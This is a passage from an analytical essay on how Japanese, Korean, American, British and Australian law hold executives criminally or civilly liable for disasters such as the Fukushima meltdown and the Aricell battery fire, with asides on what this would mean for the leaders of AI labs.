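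This became the anxiety theory, and its best-known advocate was the legal scholar Hideo Fujiki. Funayama quotes Fujiki as saying in 1975 that he aimed to find ways to control the destructive side of business as technology advanced. Masahide Maeda, another criminal law scholar, describes the theory as a product of its time in his commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025). In the early post-war years, scholars wanted to protect useful activities such as driving, so they argued that a person who took reasonable precautions was not negligent even if an accident was foreseeable. When pollution scandals changed the public mood, the same emphasis on precautions allowed courts to demand very strict ones, even where the accident was hard to foresee. Maeda thinks theories of negligence mostly follow such changes in public attitudes rather than cause them.

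The Morinaga conviction arguably did not need the anxiety theory. A production chief who did not know what he was buying could have foreseen the basic course of events, which was that an unsuitable chemical would get into the milk and poison babies. The precaution was also very cheap, since he only had to specify the right grade. The theory is much harder to defend when someone uses an equally vague fear to demand an expensive measure.

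### The Kawaji Prince Hotel fire

The Kawaji Prince Hotel had room for about 250 guests in two buildings joined by passages, an old one of five storeys and a newer one of two. On the afternoon of 20 November 1980, the flame from the construction worker's cutting tool got into a gap in the wall of the women's bath. Smoke spread into the old building through the passages, which had no fire doors, and rose up staircases that were not closed off from the bedrooms. Matsumiya adds that the staff thought the alarm bell was a false alarm, and that faulty hydrants stopped them from putting out the fire early.

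The defendant was the director who actually ran the hotel, partly because her husband had lost interest in it. She gave the staff orders, maintained the buildings and had new ones built. The hotel's general manager needed her consent for anything beyond small purchases and asked for her instructions on fire safety. Nobody had appointed a fire manager. The Supreme Court therefore held that she had to write a fire plan and hold drills, or order a senior employee to do so, and that the fire doors and compartments were her own responsibility. The trial court had sentenced her to two and a half years in prison but suspended the sentences of her husband and the worker who started the fire.

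The Supreme Court concluded that she could easily have foreseen that, once a fire started, staff might find it late or fail to put it out, and guests who did not know the building could die. She could not have foreseen how this fire would start, but the court did not require that. A hotel takes in strangers day and night, so there is always some danger of fire, and she knew from the fire station and the prefecture that her hotel was not ready for one.

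Matsumiya had already criticised the lower courts for reasoning in this way. In his view, the danger that people will die "once a fire starts" is too abstract for a crime of causing death. He argues that negligence and intention should concern the same facts, which the intentional offender foresaw and the negligent one only could have foreseen. The president of the Hotel New Japan knew that guests would probably die if a fire broke out. If that is all the law requires a person to foresee, he was guilty of murder, which hardly anyone believes. Matsumiya concludes that negligence must require something more concrete to be foreseeable. Otherwise, he says, courts are really punishing bad fire precautions and using the deaths as the occasion to do so, which leads back to the anxiety theory. He suggests that the legislature could instead make dangerous fire management an offence in its own right.

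The comparison is clever, but it overlooks conscious negligence, which Japanese law has long recognised. A person who sees a risk but trusts that nothing will happen is merely negligent, whereas murder also requires accepting that someone may die. A hotel owner who knows that her guests would be trapped in a fire but assumes there will never be one is a good example. The knowledge of the owner in this case was not especially vague either. She could not say how a fire would start, but officials had told her which doors and compartments were missing and what smoke would do without them.

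### The JR West derailment

Courts were much stricter about foresight after a derailment in the city of Amagasaki in April 2005. A West Japan Railway Company (JR West) train left the track on a curve, killing 106 passengers and the driver and injuring 493 people.

In 1996 JR West reduced the curve's radius from 600 metres to 304 so that trains could run through to a new line. This roughly doubled the sideways force on a train at any given speed, and the speed limit fell from 95 km/h to 70. A rush-hour train would now overturn at about 105 to 110 km/h, but drivers could go at up to 120 on the straight before the curve. The driver in the 2005 crash entered the curve at about 115. An automatic train stop, which brakes a train that exceeds the speed limit, could have slowed him down. JR West was already fitting one along this line, but it did not come into use until June 2005, two months after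 the crash.

Prosecutors charged only the company's former safety director, who had been head of railway operations when the new curve opened. *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性* (Maeda, 2017) reports that they relied partly on his knowledge of an earlier derailment in Hokkaido, after which he had said, in effect, that an automatic stop would have prevented it. They declined to charge three successive presidents, but under rules that took effect in 2009, a panel of citizens can force a prosecution by voting for it twice, and the court then appoints lawyers to prosecute. The panel did so in March 2010. *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution* (Kitagawa, 2014) explains that the system is supposed to make prosecutions reflect public opinion, but that most of the trials it had produced by then had ended in acquittals.

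The Kobe District Court acquitted the safety director in 2012. It found no proof that he knew, or could easily have known, that this particular curve was dangerous. The prosecutors argued that he only had to foresee that a derailment would happen some day. The court said, in a passage Funayama quotes, that such foresight was hardly different from a feeling of anxiety. The prosecutors also argued that a railway must constantly research every possible accident. The court answered that the company's duties did not lower the standard for convicting one of its officials.

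The three presidents had even less to do with individual curves. The head of railway operations decided which curves to equip with automatic stops, so the presidents rarely saw information about particular ones. JR West had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, and nobody in the company had identified this one as more dangerous than the others. The Supreme Court (2017) upheld the presidents' acquittals because no law had required automatic stops on curves and most railways had not fitted them. Only 13 of 113 private railways had.

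The court-appointed lawyers relied on the hotel fire cases. They argued that if it was enough to know what would happen once a fire started, it should be enough to know what would happen once a driver went much too fast. Justice Yoshinobu Onuki replied in a separate opinion that the hotel owners had known they lacked precautions the law required, while the railway presidents had broken no rule about curves. He reasoned that if knowing in general that drivers make mistakes were enough, JR West would have had to equip a vast number of curves at once, under threat of criminal punishment. In his view, the foresight a court requires depends on the measure it says the defendant should have taken.

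Funayama thinks the prosecutors went wrong from the start by trying to prove that the safety director knew about this curve. In his view, management negligence does not depend on foreseeing the particular accident. The director should have had his staff search the network for dangerous places and fit automatic stops there, he argues, and the fact that nobody reported the curve is no excuse, because the director should have created a system that brought him such reports. Funayama compares this to driving in the rain, when a sensible driver slows down and turns on the lights without first working out which accident might happen. He does not think the lack of a specific rule matters either, since a railway that sells a ticket takes on a duty to carry the passenger safely.

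JR West has since accepted much of this. In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, a Chinese version of a statement prepared almost 16 years after the crash, the company calls it an organisational accident and blames its own failure to establish a system in which the whole organisation ensured safety.

The acquittal of the presidents seems right on the charge the court had to decide. They could not have picked out one curve among thousands from the information they had. A charge based on the failure to search for dangerous curves would have been more promising, because it would have required them to foresee only that some curves were dangerous. After the accident, the transport ministry adopted a formula for the risk of overturning, and under it this curve required automatic stopping equipment. But no railway in Japan had used the formula in this way before 2005. The prosecution would still have had to prove that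 a proper search would have found the danger, and that JR West would then have fitted the equipment in time.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had received a numerical estimate of the tsunami risk. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the sea off north-eastern Japan. Its experts wrote that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, capable of causing a great tsunami, could happen anywhere along a stretch of ocean trench that passes Fukushima. They put the chance for the entire stretch at about 20% within 30 years, or around 0.7% a year.

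Other experts were less sure. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants five months earlier, and its model included no source of such tsunamis in the trench off Fukushima. In March 2003 the research headquarters itself rated both the location and the probability in its assessment as somewhat unreliable.

In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered very rare tsunamis. TEPCO had a related company apply the engineers' method to the 2002 assessment. In spring 2008 that company reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main buildings stood on ground at 10 metres, measured from the same level.

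By early August, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division had told his superior that the company would ask the civil engineers' society to study the assessment, because parts of it were unclear, and then build defences according to the result. TEPCO gave the estimate to the government on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the whole site and cut off the power needed to cool the reactors. Hydrogen explosions on 12 and 14 March injured 13 people. The charges also covered the deaths of 44 people because of the evacuation, many of them after long journeys and waits.

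Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted the company's chairman, who had been president before 2008, and the two heads of the nuclear division, who both later became vice-presidents. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023. The chairman died in October 2024. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittals of the other two on 5 March.

The courts asked whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than 10 metres, not an earthquake of magnitude 9.0, which fits the rule about the basic course of events. The Supreme Court required the executives to have been aware of a "realistic possibility" of such a wave, and it accepted the lower courts' finding that the 2002 assessment had not given them that awareness. The experts had offered no positive evidence that most specialists would accept, the headquarters had little confidence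 in its own conclusion, and neither nuclear regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it in their planning.

### Why a shutdown needed stronger evidence

A sea wall or watertight doors would have been the obvious remedy for a 15.7-metre wave, but the prosecuting lawyers could not prove that TEPCO would have finished such work before March 2011 and that it would have prevented the accident. They argued instead that the company should have shut the plant down until its defences were ready, which made the executives easier to defend.

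The Tokyo High Court reasoned that a measure as drastic as stopping a nuclear plant requires strong evidence of danger. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity and, in the court's view, could not give up a substantial part of its output for vague reasons. The Supreme Court found this assessment sound.

The prosecution could not show that a modest measure would have worked in time, though it would have required less foresight than a shutdown. A shutdown would have been quick, but it required more foresight than the executives had.

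Maeda defends the result. He describes negligence as a balance between the value of the activity, how serious and foreseeable the possible harm was, and how much the public expects people to do to avoid it. The prosecuting lawyers had argued that the public demands absolute safety from nuclear power, and Maeda replies that an absolute demand leaves nothing to balance. He also quotes another scholar, Takuto Yasuda, who thinks criminal law should tolerate no risk from plants that can cause irreversible damage.

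Maeda is right that some balancing is necessary, since every large industrial plant could kill someone. But the balance in this case looks lopsided, because the judges gave clear weight to the burden of a shutdown and the public's need for electricity, and said much less about how terrible a meltdown would be. A small chance of having to evacuate several towns justifies a stronger response than an equally small chance of losing a week's output. The seriousness of the harm should have lowered the level of foresight required, just as the burden of the measure raised it.

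Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals on the charge as the lawyers had framed it. He wrote that to close the plant on their own authority, the executives would have needed enough evidence to justify the decision to everyone with a stake in TEPCO. But he thought they had a much simpler duty to report the 2008 estimate to the government promptly. TEPCO took more than two years and ten months to report it.

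Kusano then considered what a prompt report might have achieved. The government could order a plant to meet its technical standards. Each reactor also had to stop for an official inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met those standards, so every reactor on the 10-metre ground would have been out of operation within 13 months of such an order. The government could have issued the order as late as roughly 22 months after April 2008 and still had the reactors off before the tsunami. Kusano admitted that he could not be sure it would have acted, and the point was not part of the charge. His argument is still the most useful in the judgment, because reporting an estimate takes almost no effort and an executive needs very little certainty to justify it.

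TEPCO's shareholders had sued the directors in the civil courts for ¥22 trillion over the same events, claiming that they had failed in their duty to the company. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion. It treated the 2002 assessment as reliable enough to require action, and found that making the main buildings and key equipment rooms watertight could well have prevented the disaster. Watertight doors are a far smaller step than a shutdown, so it is unsurprising that the court accepted weaker evidence of the danger. But the judges also disagreed with the criminal courts about the science. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award because it did not think the assessment had given the executives enough reason to expect such a tsunami.

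### Vague fears and deliberate ignorance

The case for requiring specific foresight starts from the fact that everyone who runs something dangerous has vague fears. A careful safety department will list hundreds of things that could go wrong, most of which never will. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a memo that mentioned it. If that memo is enough for a conviction, the executive goes to prison mainly because he was unlucky, since many others shared the same fear. Such a rule would also give executives no practical guidance. A railway president who knows only that some curve might be dangerous cannot tell which of 2,000 to fix first, and the only safe response may be to stop running trains.

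The opposing argument is that a strict requirement rewards executives who avoid finding out. JR West's presidents benefited because details about particular curves did not reach them, although they were responsible for how information moved through the company. TEPCO's plan to consult the civil engineers' society helped show that its executives did not yet see the wave as a realistic possibility. Further study was a reasonable response to a disputed forecast. But if asking for more research always protects an executive, a company can keep a warning officially uncertain for years while it keeps operating, and an executive who never commissions a study may be even better protected.

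The argument about deliberate ignorance is stronger, but it does not justify returning to the anxiety theory for every kind of measure. The courts' own reasoning offers a better answer, because if closing a plant requires strong evidence, then commissioning a study, passing on an estimate or asking staff to rank the most dangerous curves should require much less. A vague but reasonable fear could oblige an executive to investigate, and the findings would then determine whether he had to do something more expensive. Convictions would still not be easy, because the prosecution would have to prove that an investigation would have uncovered the danger and that somebody would have acted on it before people died.

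### Notice of a disaster that has not happened yet

In the Kawaji case, the appeal court counted a long series of earlier hotel fires against the defendant, because hotel owners could have learned of the danger from them. With a new technology, there may be no earlier disaster, few legal rules and no settled practice among competitors, so an executive can truthfully say that nothing like this had happened before. The Ikoma fire case shows that a defendant can still be held responsible when the mechanism was unforeseeable, provided the danger itself was foreseeable, but the executive must have had some warning of that danger.

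A warning from experts may show that an executive could have foreseen the harm. The TEPCO judgment suggests that courts will look at whether other specialists accepted the warning, how confident the experts who gave it were, and whether public bodies acted on it. These questions are sensible for earthquakes, which scientists have studied for a long time, but harder to apply to a new technology, because experts often agree only after the first serious accident. If judges insist on agreement, the first victims will have almost no chance of seeing anyone convicted. It would be fairer to ask how directly the warning applied to the executive's own operation. Officials told the Kawaji hotel's owner what her own building lacked, for example, which is more direct than a general theory about fires.

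Near misses may be better evidence, because they come from experience. At the beach in Akashi, the officials knew that the sand had repeatedly caved in along the south jetty and near the southern end of the east one, and they had worked out that broken plates were letting it escape. The Supreme Court dismissed their appeals even though the child fell through at a different spot, near the middle of the east jetty. The derailment in Hokkaido was much weaker evidence against JR West's safety director, because it happened on another company's line and he could not learn from it which of his own curves was dangerous. A near miss is therefore the strongest evidence when it happens in the executive's own organisation and he already understands the cause.

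Funayama would also expect managers to learn from other companies' accidents. That seems reasonable in a young industry where a few companies build very similar products, because a failure at one may reveal a good deal about the others.

An executive's own words can also show what he knew. Prosecutors unsuccessfully used the safety director's remark about automatic stops against him. In the Karuizawa case, the Tokyo High Court found that the president knew his company's reply to the regulator contained false statements. This knowledge helped show that he could no longer trust his manager.

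Public statements about a product's dangers need to be weighed more carefully. A chief executive's warning that artificial intelligence could one day cause a catastrophe is weak evidence that the executive could have foreseen a particular harm, because it is so general. A safety framework can be far more specific. If a lab has published that a model with a certain ability could help someone carry out a deadly attack, and then finds that ability when it tests its own model, its leaders can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

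Companies may publish less about their safety testing if prosecutors can use what they disclose against them. Courts could reduce that incentive by refusing to treat a lack of published results as proof that executives could not have foreseen the harm. A lab that never ran an evaluation should not be in a better position than one that ran it and published the result, at least where its leaders had good reason to run the test and it was readily available.

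## Choosing a legal route: how other countries reach the executive

Japanese prosecutors have to argue after each disaster about what safety system the executive had a duty to provide and whether they could have foreseen the harm. South Korea's legislature settled much of this in advance by writing the required safety system into a statute. Other countries hold senior people responsible in other ways, most of which make one part of the case easier to prove but limit who can be punished or for what.

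### South Korea's list of duties

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, the person who runs a business commits a crime if they fail to take the required safety measures and someone dies as a result. The penalty is at least one year in prison, a fine of up to one billion won (about $750,000), or both, according to the English text in KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). The one-year minimum applies only if the judge chooses prison, and the judge can still suspend the term. Jang (장, 2026) reports in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* that courts have suspended the terms of nine in ten people sentenced to prison at first instance.

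The company faces a separate fine of up to five billion won unless it took proper care to prevent the breach. If the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent, the company may also owe the victims up to five times their loss.

The Act's Enforcement Decree, which Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처, 2025) publishes in *중대재해처벌법*, divides the safety system for workers into nine tasks. The head of the business must:

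1. set safety goals and a management policy;
2. create a dedicated safety unit, if the business is large (usually 500 or more regular employees);
3. have a procedure for finding and fixing the hazards of that particular business;
4. set a safety budget and make sure that staff spend it on safety;
5. give safety managers the authority and money they need, and assess their work;
6. employ the number of safety specialists that the law requires;
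7. ask workers for their views and act on them where necessary;
8. have a manual for stopping work, evacuating people and rescuing the injured;
9. check that contractors are able to work safely.

The head must check most of these tasks at least every six months and keep written records for five years, so an executive who did nothing will have no records to show the court. Under the fifth task, a Korean court could have found the Taiyo store's president personally in breach because the store's fire manager had no power.

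Moon reported in *Presentation of 9 Mandatory Requirements... Allocation of Personnel and Budget* that, before the Act took effect, labour ministry officials said appointing a safety officer would not exempt the chief executive. The Act's wording had appeared to allow this, because it applies to the person with overall charge of the business "or" to someone who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". The officials also said that a safety head in a staff-level post would hardly ever be liable.

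The Supreme Court of Korea did not rule on the point until October 2026, in a case about a battery factory.

### The Aricell fire

Aricell made lithium batteries in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. On 24 June 2024, batteries exploded on the second floor of one of its buildings, where workers were inspecting and packing them. The fire killed 23 people, 17 of them Chinese nationals. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between the exit and the work area where rescuers found 21 of the bodies, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026).

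The company had received several warnings. Batteries exploded there three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and from 2023 the company stopped carrying out risk assessments. Two days before the fire, a battery from the same production period exploded. Prosecutors said the company should have stopped work on the other batteries from that period, tested them and stored them separately. Choi Ki-cheol (최기철, 2026) explains in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* that the company instead piled them up in the workshop. The Karuizawa bus company made a similar mistake with its untested driver.

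In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, who ran the company's operations, to 15 years in prison each. Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026) describes the father's sentence as the heaviest since the Act took effect. In April 2026 an appeal court cut the terms to four years for the father and seven for the son. On 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling and an 800 million won fine for the company.

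The Supreme Court defined the head of the business as the person who in practice has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety chief can share the liability only if the head has delegated comparable authority, including final decisions within an allotted budget. Even then, the head remains liable for anything the safety chief cannot decide alone. Nobody else at Aricell had that authority, so the duties belonged to Park. The Japanese court reasoned similarly about the president of the Hotel New Japan, who alone could order sprinklers.

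Park argued that the company had rules and plans for risk assessment. The court ruled that these rules and plans did not count as a hazard procedure because they did not specifically address lithium, which can explode. Under a similar law, an AI lab whose safety policy would suit any software company could expect a similar ruling.

Even when a law lists an executive's duties, prosecutors must still prove causation. The appeal court found that Aricell had no criteria for assessing its safety managers, which plainly breached the fifth task, but that the prosecution had not proved this contributed to the deaths. It also cleared Park over the safety goals. His conviction rested on the missing hazard procedure, budget and emergency manual.

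The sentences were also shorter because of settlements with the bereaved families and because some charges failed. According to Jung, the appeal court read the workplace rules as requiring an emergency exit for each building, not each floor, so the son had not broken them. A weakness of detailed rules is that a workplace can comply with them and still leave people trapped. The court upheld the son's conviction for professional negligence, the Korean counterpart of Japan's Article 211, because he had been careless in other ways.

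The father received the shorter sentence, which is odd under a law aimed at the person at the top. The son was guilty of more offences, which may explain the difference. Choi Kyung-rim (최경림, 2026) reports in *‘23명 참사’ 아리셀 대표 징역 4년 확정… 유족 ‘울분’* that labour groups feared the ruling would justify light punishment in future cases.

### What a list can miss

Chief executives win some of these cases. A worker at an air cargo company in Incheon died after being trapped between the wheel and body of a towing tractor he was repairing. Seoul Shinmun's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (서울신문, 2026) reports that the court acquitted the chief executive under the Act but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and the team leader under other laws. The Act's supporters presumably wanted to avoid this result, though it may have been right if the company's safety system was sound.

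*Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022) argues more broadly that because Korean law punishes employers for breaking specified rules, investigators concentrate on counting violations when they should be looking for the main causes of accidents. The Aricell ruling partly answers this criticism, since the court refused to accept paperwork that did not address the main hazard. But a court can do that only after people have died, and until then a company may reasonably think that complete paperwork will protect it.

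In October 2026 the legislature also passed an amendment to a separate safety statute that targets companies themselves. It allows a surcharge of up to 5% of operating profit when an employer's breaches kill three or more workers within a year (Kim [김], 2026, *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*).

The Act's main limit for AI is the kind of accident it covers. One chapter protects workers, and another protects the public from defects in products, public facilities and transport. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which clearly includes a robot but probably not an AI model that people use over the internet. If a Korean lab's model helped someone commit a murder, prosecutors would struggle to use the Act.

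### Convicting an American officer who did not know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows American courts to convict an officer who neither took part in an offence nor knew of it. It began with a small drug company in Buffalo, New York, which bought medicines from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the medicines were mislabelled and one was not of the required strength. The jury could not agree whether the company was guilty but convicted its general manager, Joseph Dotterweich, who had no personal part in the shipments. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves from bad medicines, so the law may place the risk on people who have "a responsible share" in supplying them.

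*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him about unclean conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. Its inspectors then found signs of rats and mice at a warehouse in Baltimore and wrote to him about it. When they returned in March 1972, they still found contaminated food. Park said he had asked the company's legal vice-president about the letter and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. He said he did not think he could have done anything more useful.

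The jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that an officer has a duty to find and correct violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. Prosecutors have to show that the officer had the authority, through his position, to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The earlier trouble in Philadelphia helped the prosecution of Park because it showed that he could not safely rely on the same people and procedures as before. The president of the Karuizawa bus company lost his reliance defence for a similar reason.

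An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Once he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Courts interpret the defence narrowly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds were getting into a food warehouse in Hawaii. Its managers had ordered wire netting to keep them out, but the FDA inspected before it was in place. The appeal court upheld the convictions because netting was an obvious remedy that the company could have installed sooner. The defence would fail for the same reason if an AI lab's chief executive argued that a safety test was still unfinished on release day, because the executive could have ordered the test earlier or postponed the release.

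Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine requires any fault. Three justices dissented in *Park* because they thought the jury should have had to find Park negligent, and that the trial judge's instructions had let it convict him more or less because of his job. The disagreement mattered little when the penalty was $250, but it mattered more after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that American health officials estimated had made about 56,000 people ill. The outbreak came from eggs produced by an Iowa company that Austin DeCoster owned and ran with his son Peter. Both men pleaded guilty to the basic food offence on the agreed basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison.

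The DeCosters appealed, arguing that it is unconstitutional to imprison someone for an offence he did not know about. In 2016 the federal appeal court rejected this by two votes to one. One judge in the majority wrote that the doctrine does require negligence, and that the DeCosters had been negligent because they knew of earlier salmonella problems and did too little about them. This is the better reading, since an officer who has taken every sensible precaution doesn't deserve prison because of his position, and the "powerless" defence is too narrow to protect him reliably.

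The doctrine is also limited to cases with an underlying offence. Courts apply it mainly under food, drug and environmental statutes, and the Clean Water Act expressly names responsible corporate officers. A first food or drug offence without intent to deceive carries a maximum of one year in prison. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device under the food and drug statute, so the head of a company selling it could face such a charge. No comparable federal offence covers releasing an untested general-purpose model.

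Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that developers should be liable through corporate governance and strict-liability offences (which require no guilty state of mind) for public harm and systemic risks. Krook is responding to cases in which an AI agent commits a crime that neither its user nor its developer could have predicted, so that under ordinary rules nobody is responsible. Strict liability would close that gap, but an executive would not know what to prevent under an offence of causing "systemic risk", whereas Park knew that he had to keep rats out of the food. Failing to run a required evaluation would be a much fairer basis for a strict-liability offence.

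### The oversight duty in Delaware

American shareholders can also sue directors and officers for failing to monitor the company. They usually do so in Delaware, where many large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main business, are incorporated. These are derivative suits, which shareholders bring on behalf of the company for harm done to it.

The oversight duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, held that directors must try in good faith to have a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so. He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. In 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors are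 liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an important exception. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made, closed its plants, and had to raise money on terms that hurt existing shareholders. Its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, and managers had not passed on inspectors' warnings. The directors replied that the company had cleaning manuals and government inspections, but Delaware's Supreme Court found these insufficient because they were management's arrangements and gave the board no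 information. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

In 2021 a Delaware court applied this to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors go ahead, and they settled for $237.5 million.

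Insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims. In a derivative suit, the law treats the company as the victim, so the company receives the damages. For the same reason, shareholders have no claim if a dangerous decision hurts only outsiders and the company prospers.

Until recently, nearly all of these claims were against directors. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers owe the oversight duty too. The defendant was the company's head of human resources. An officer's duty normally covers their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. Officers must also report serious warnings upwards. Under this ruling, an AI lab's head of safety could be liable for deliberately hiding an alarming test result from the board. A few weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims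 against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

Delaware judges require proof of bad faith because they do not want to second-guess business decisions with hindsight, and because directors who had to pay for every careless mistake would avoid worthwhile risks. Since 1986, the legislature has also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies have done so. Japanese company law is stricter on directors. TEPCO's shareholders won their suit without having to prove bad faith, though the judgment was later overturned.

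The bad-faith test makes some sense for business losses, since shareholders choose to take those risks, but it works less well when the people in danger are outsiders who never agreed to them. A board that sets up a safety committee, reads its reports and then makes a foolish decision is almost certainly safe from this kind of claim. The oversight duty therefore pushes boards to ask for information but does little to make them act sensibly on it. An AI lab would have trouble arguing that model safety is not central to its business, so a board with no regular safety reporting would be taking a real legal risk.

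The Blue Bell case also shows that one disaster can lead to several kinds of proceedings. Federal prosecutors charged the company's former president with fraud, but the jury could not reach a verdict. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to a minor food offence that required no proof of intent, and paid a $100,000 fine.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise and British law

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had left, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were open, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster. The official inquiry found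 that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. At the time, an English court could convict a company only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine the failings of several people to prove the company's guilt. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants because there was not enough evidence that any of them had recklessly ignored an obvious risk. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the other two.

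This rule favoured large companies, where responsibility is spread over many people. An owner who ignores a danger at a three-person firm is obviously the firm's directing mind, but a ferry company's managers can each be responsible for a small part of a disaster.

Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what people can reasonably expect, and if the way senior management ran those activities was a substantial element in the failure. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. The prosecution no longer has to find one guilty person among them. The jury may also consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged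 the failure.

The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the Act expressly prevents prosecutors from charging an individual with helping the organisation commit the offence. They can still charge a director with ordinary manslaughter, but they must prove the director's own gross negligence. The first company convicted, in 2011, was a geological firm with eight employees, after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist, so the case did little to show that the new law would work against large companies.

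Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is more useful against individuals. If a company commits a safety offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, or because of that person's neglect, the individual is also guilty and faces up to two years in prison, even if nobody died. The company's duty extends to members of the public whom its work puts at risk, and once the prosecution shows such a risk, the company has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Neglect does not require knowledge. The Court of Appeal held in 2007 that it can be enough if the circumstances should have led the officer to ask whether proper safety procedures were in place.

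As in the Taiyo case, a job title does not decide liability here. Fire inspectors found serious breaches at Foyles, a London bookshop, while its general manager was on holiday. Prosecutors charged his assistant, Francis Boal, under a fire safety law with wording similar to Section 37, and he pleaded guilty on his lawyers' advice. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1992 because "manager" meant someone with real power to decide the company's policy, and Boal only ran the shop from day to day.

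### Australia's steps for officers

British prosecutors have to show that the company committed an offence before they can use Section 37. In Australia, senior officers have a safety duty of their own. The model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, requires an officer to exercise due diligence to make sure that the business meets its safety duties. The Act spells out what this means. An officer must take reasonable steps to:

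- keep up to date on health and safety;
- understand the operations of the business and their hazards;
- make sure the business has suitable resources and processes for reducing the risks, and uses them;
- make sure it has a way to receive information about incidents and hazards, and to respond in time;
- make sure it has processes for meeting its legal duties, and follows them;
- verify that the resources and processes are really there and in use.

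An officer can be guilty even if no court has convicted the company and nobody is hurt. Ordinary breaches lead to fines, but someone who recklessly exposes a person to a risk of death or serious injury can be imprisoned. The original model law set a maximum of five years, and some governments have since raised it.

The Australian list has an advantage over the Korean one because it concerns the officer's own conduct and covers breaches that have not yet killed anyone. It also addresses deliberate ignorance, because an Australian counterpart of JR West's presidents would have to explain what he had done to ensure that details of dangerous curves reached him. An AI lab's chief executive could use the same six steps almost unchanged. The last would be the most demanding because it requires checking that the safety team has the staff and computing power it was promised.

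The duty still concerns workplace safety, although it also covers other people whom the work endangers. Applying it to harm done by someone using an AI model far from any workplace would stretch the law a long way. "Reasonable steps" is also vague enough that conscientious officers cannot always be sure they have done enough.

### Should the organisation answer instead?

All these routes to an individual are harder to use in a large organisation, because responsibility is often spread among people who each did something only slightly wrong. Some courts and scholars conclude that the organisation itself should be held responsible.

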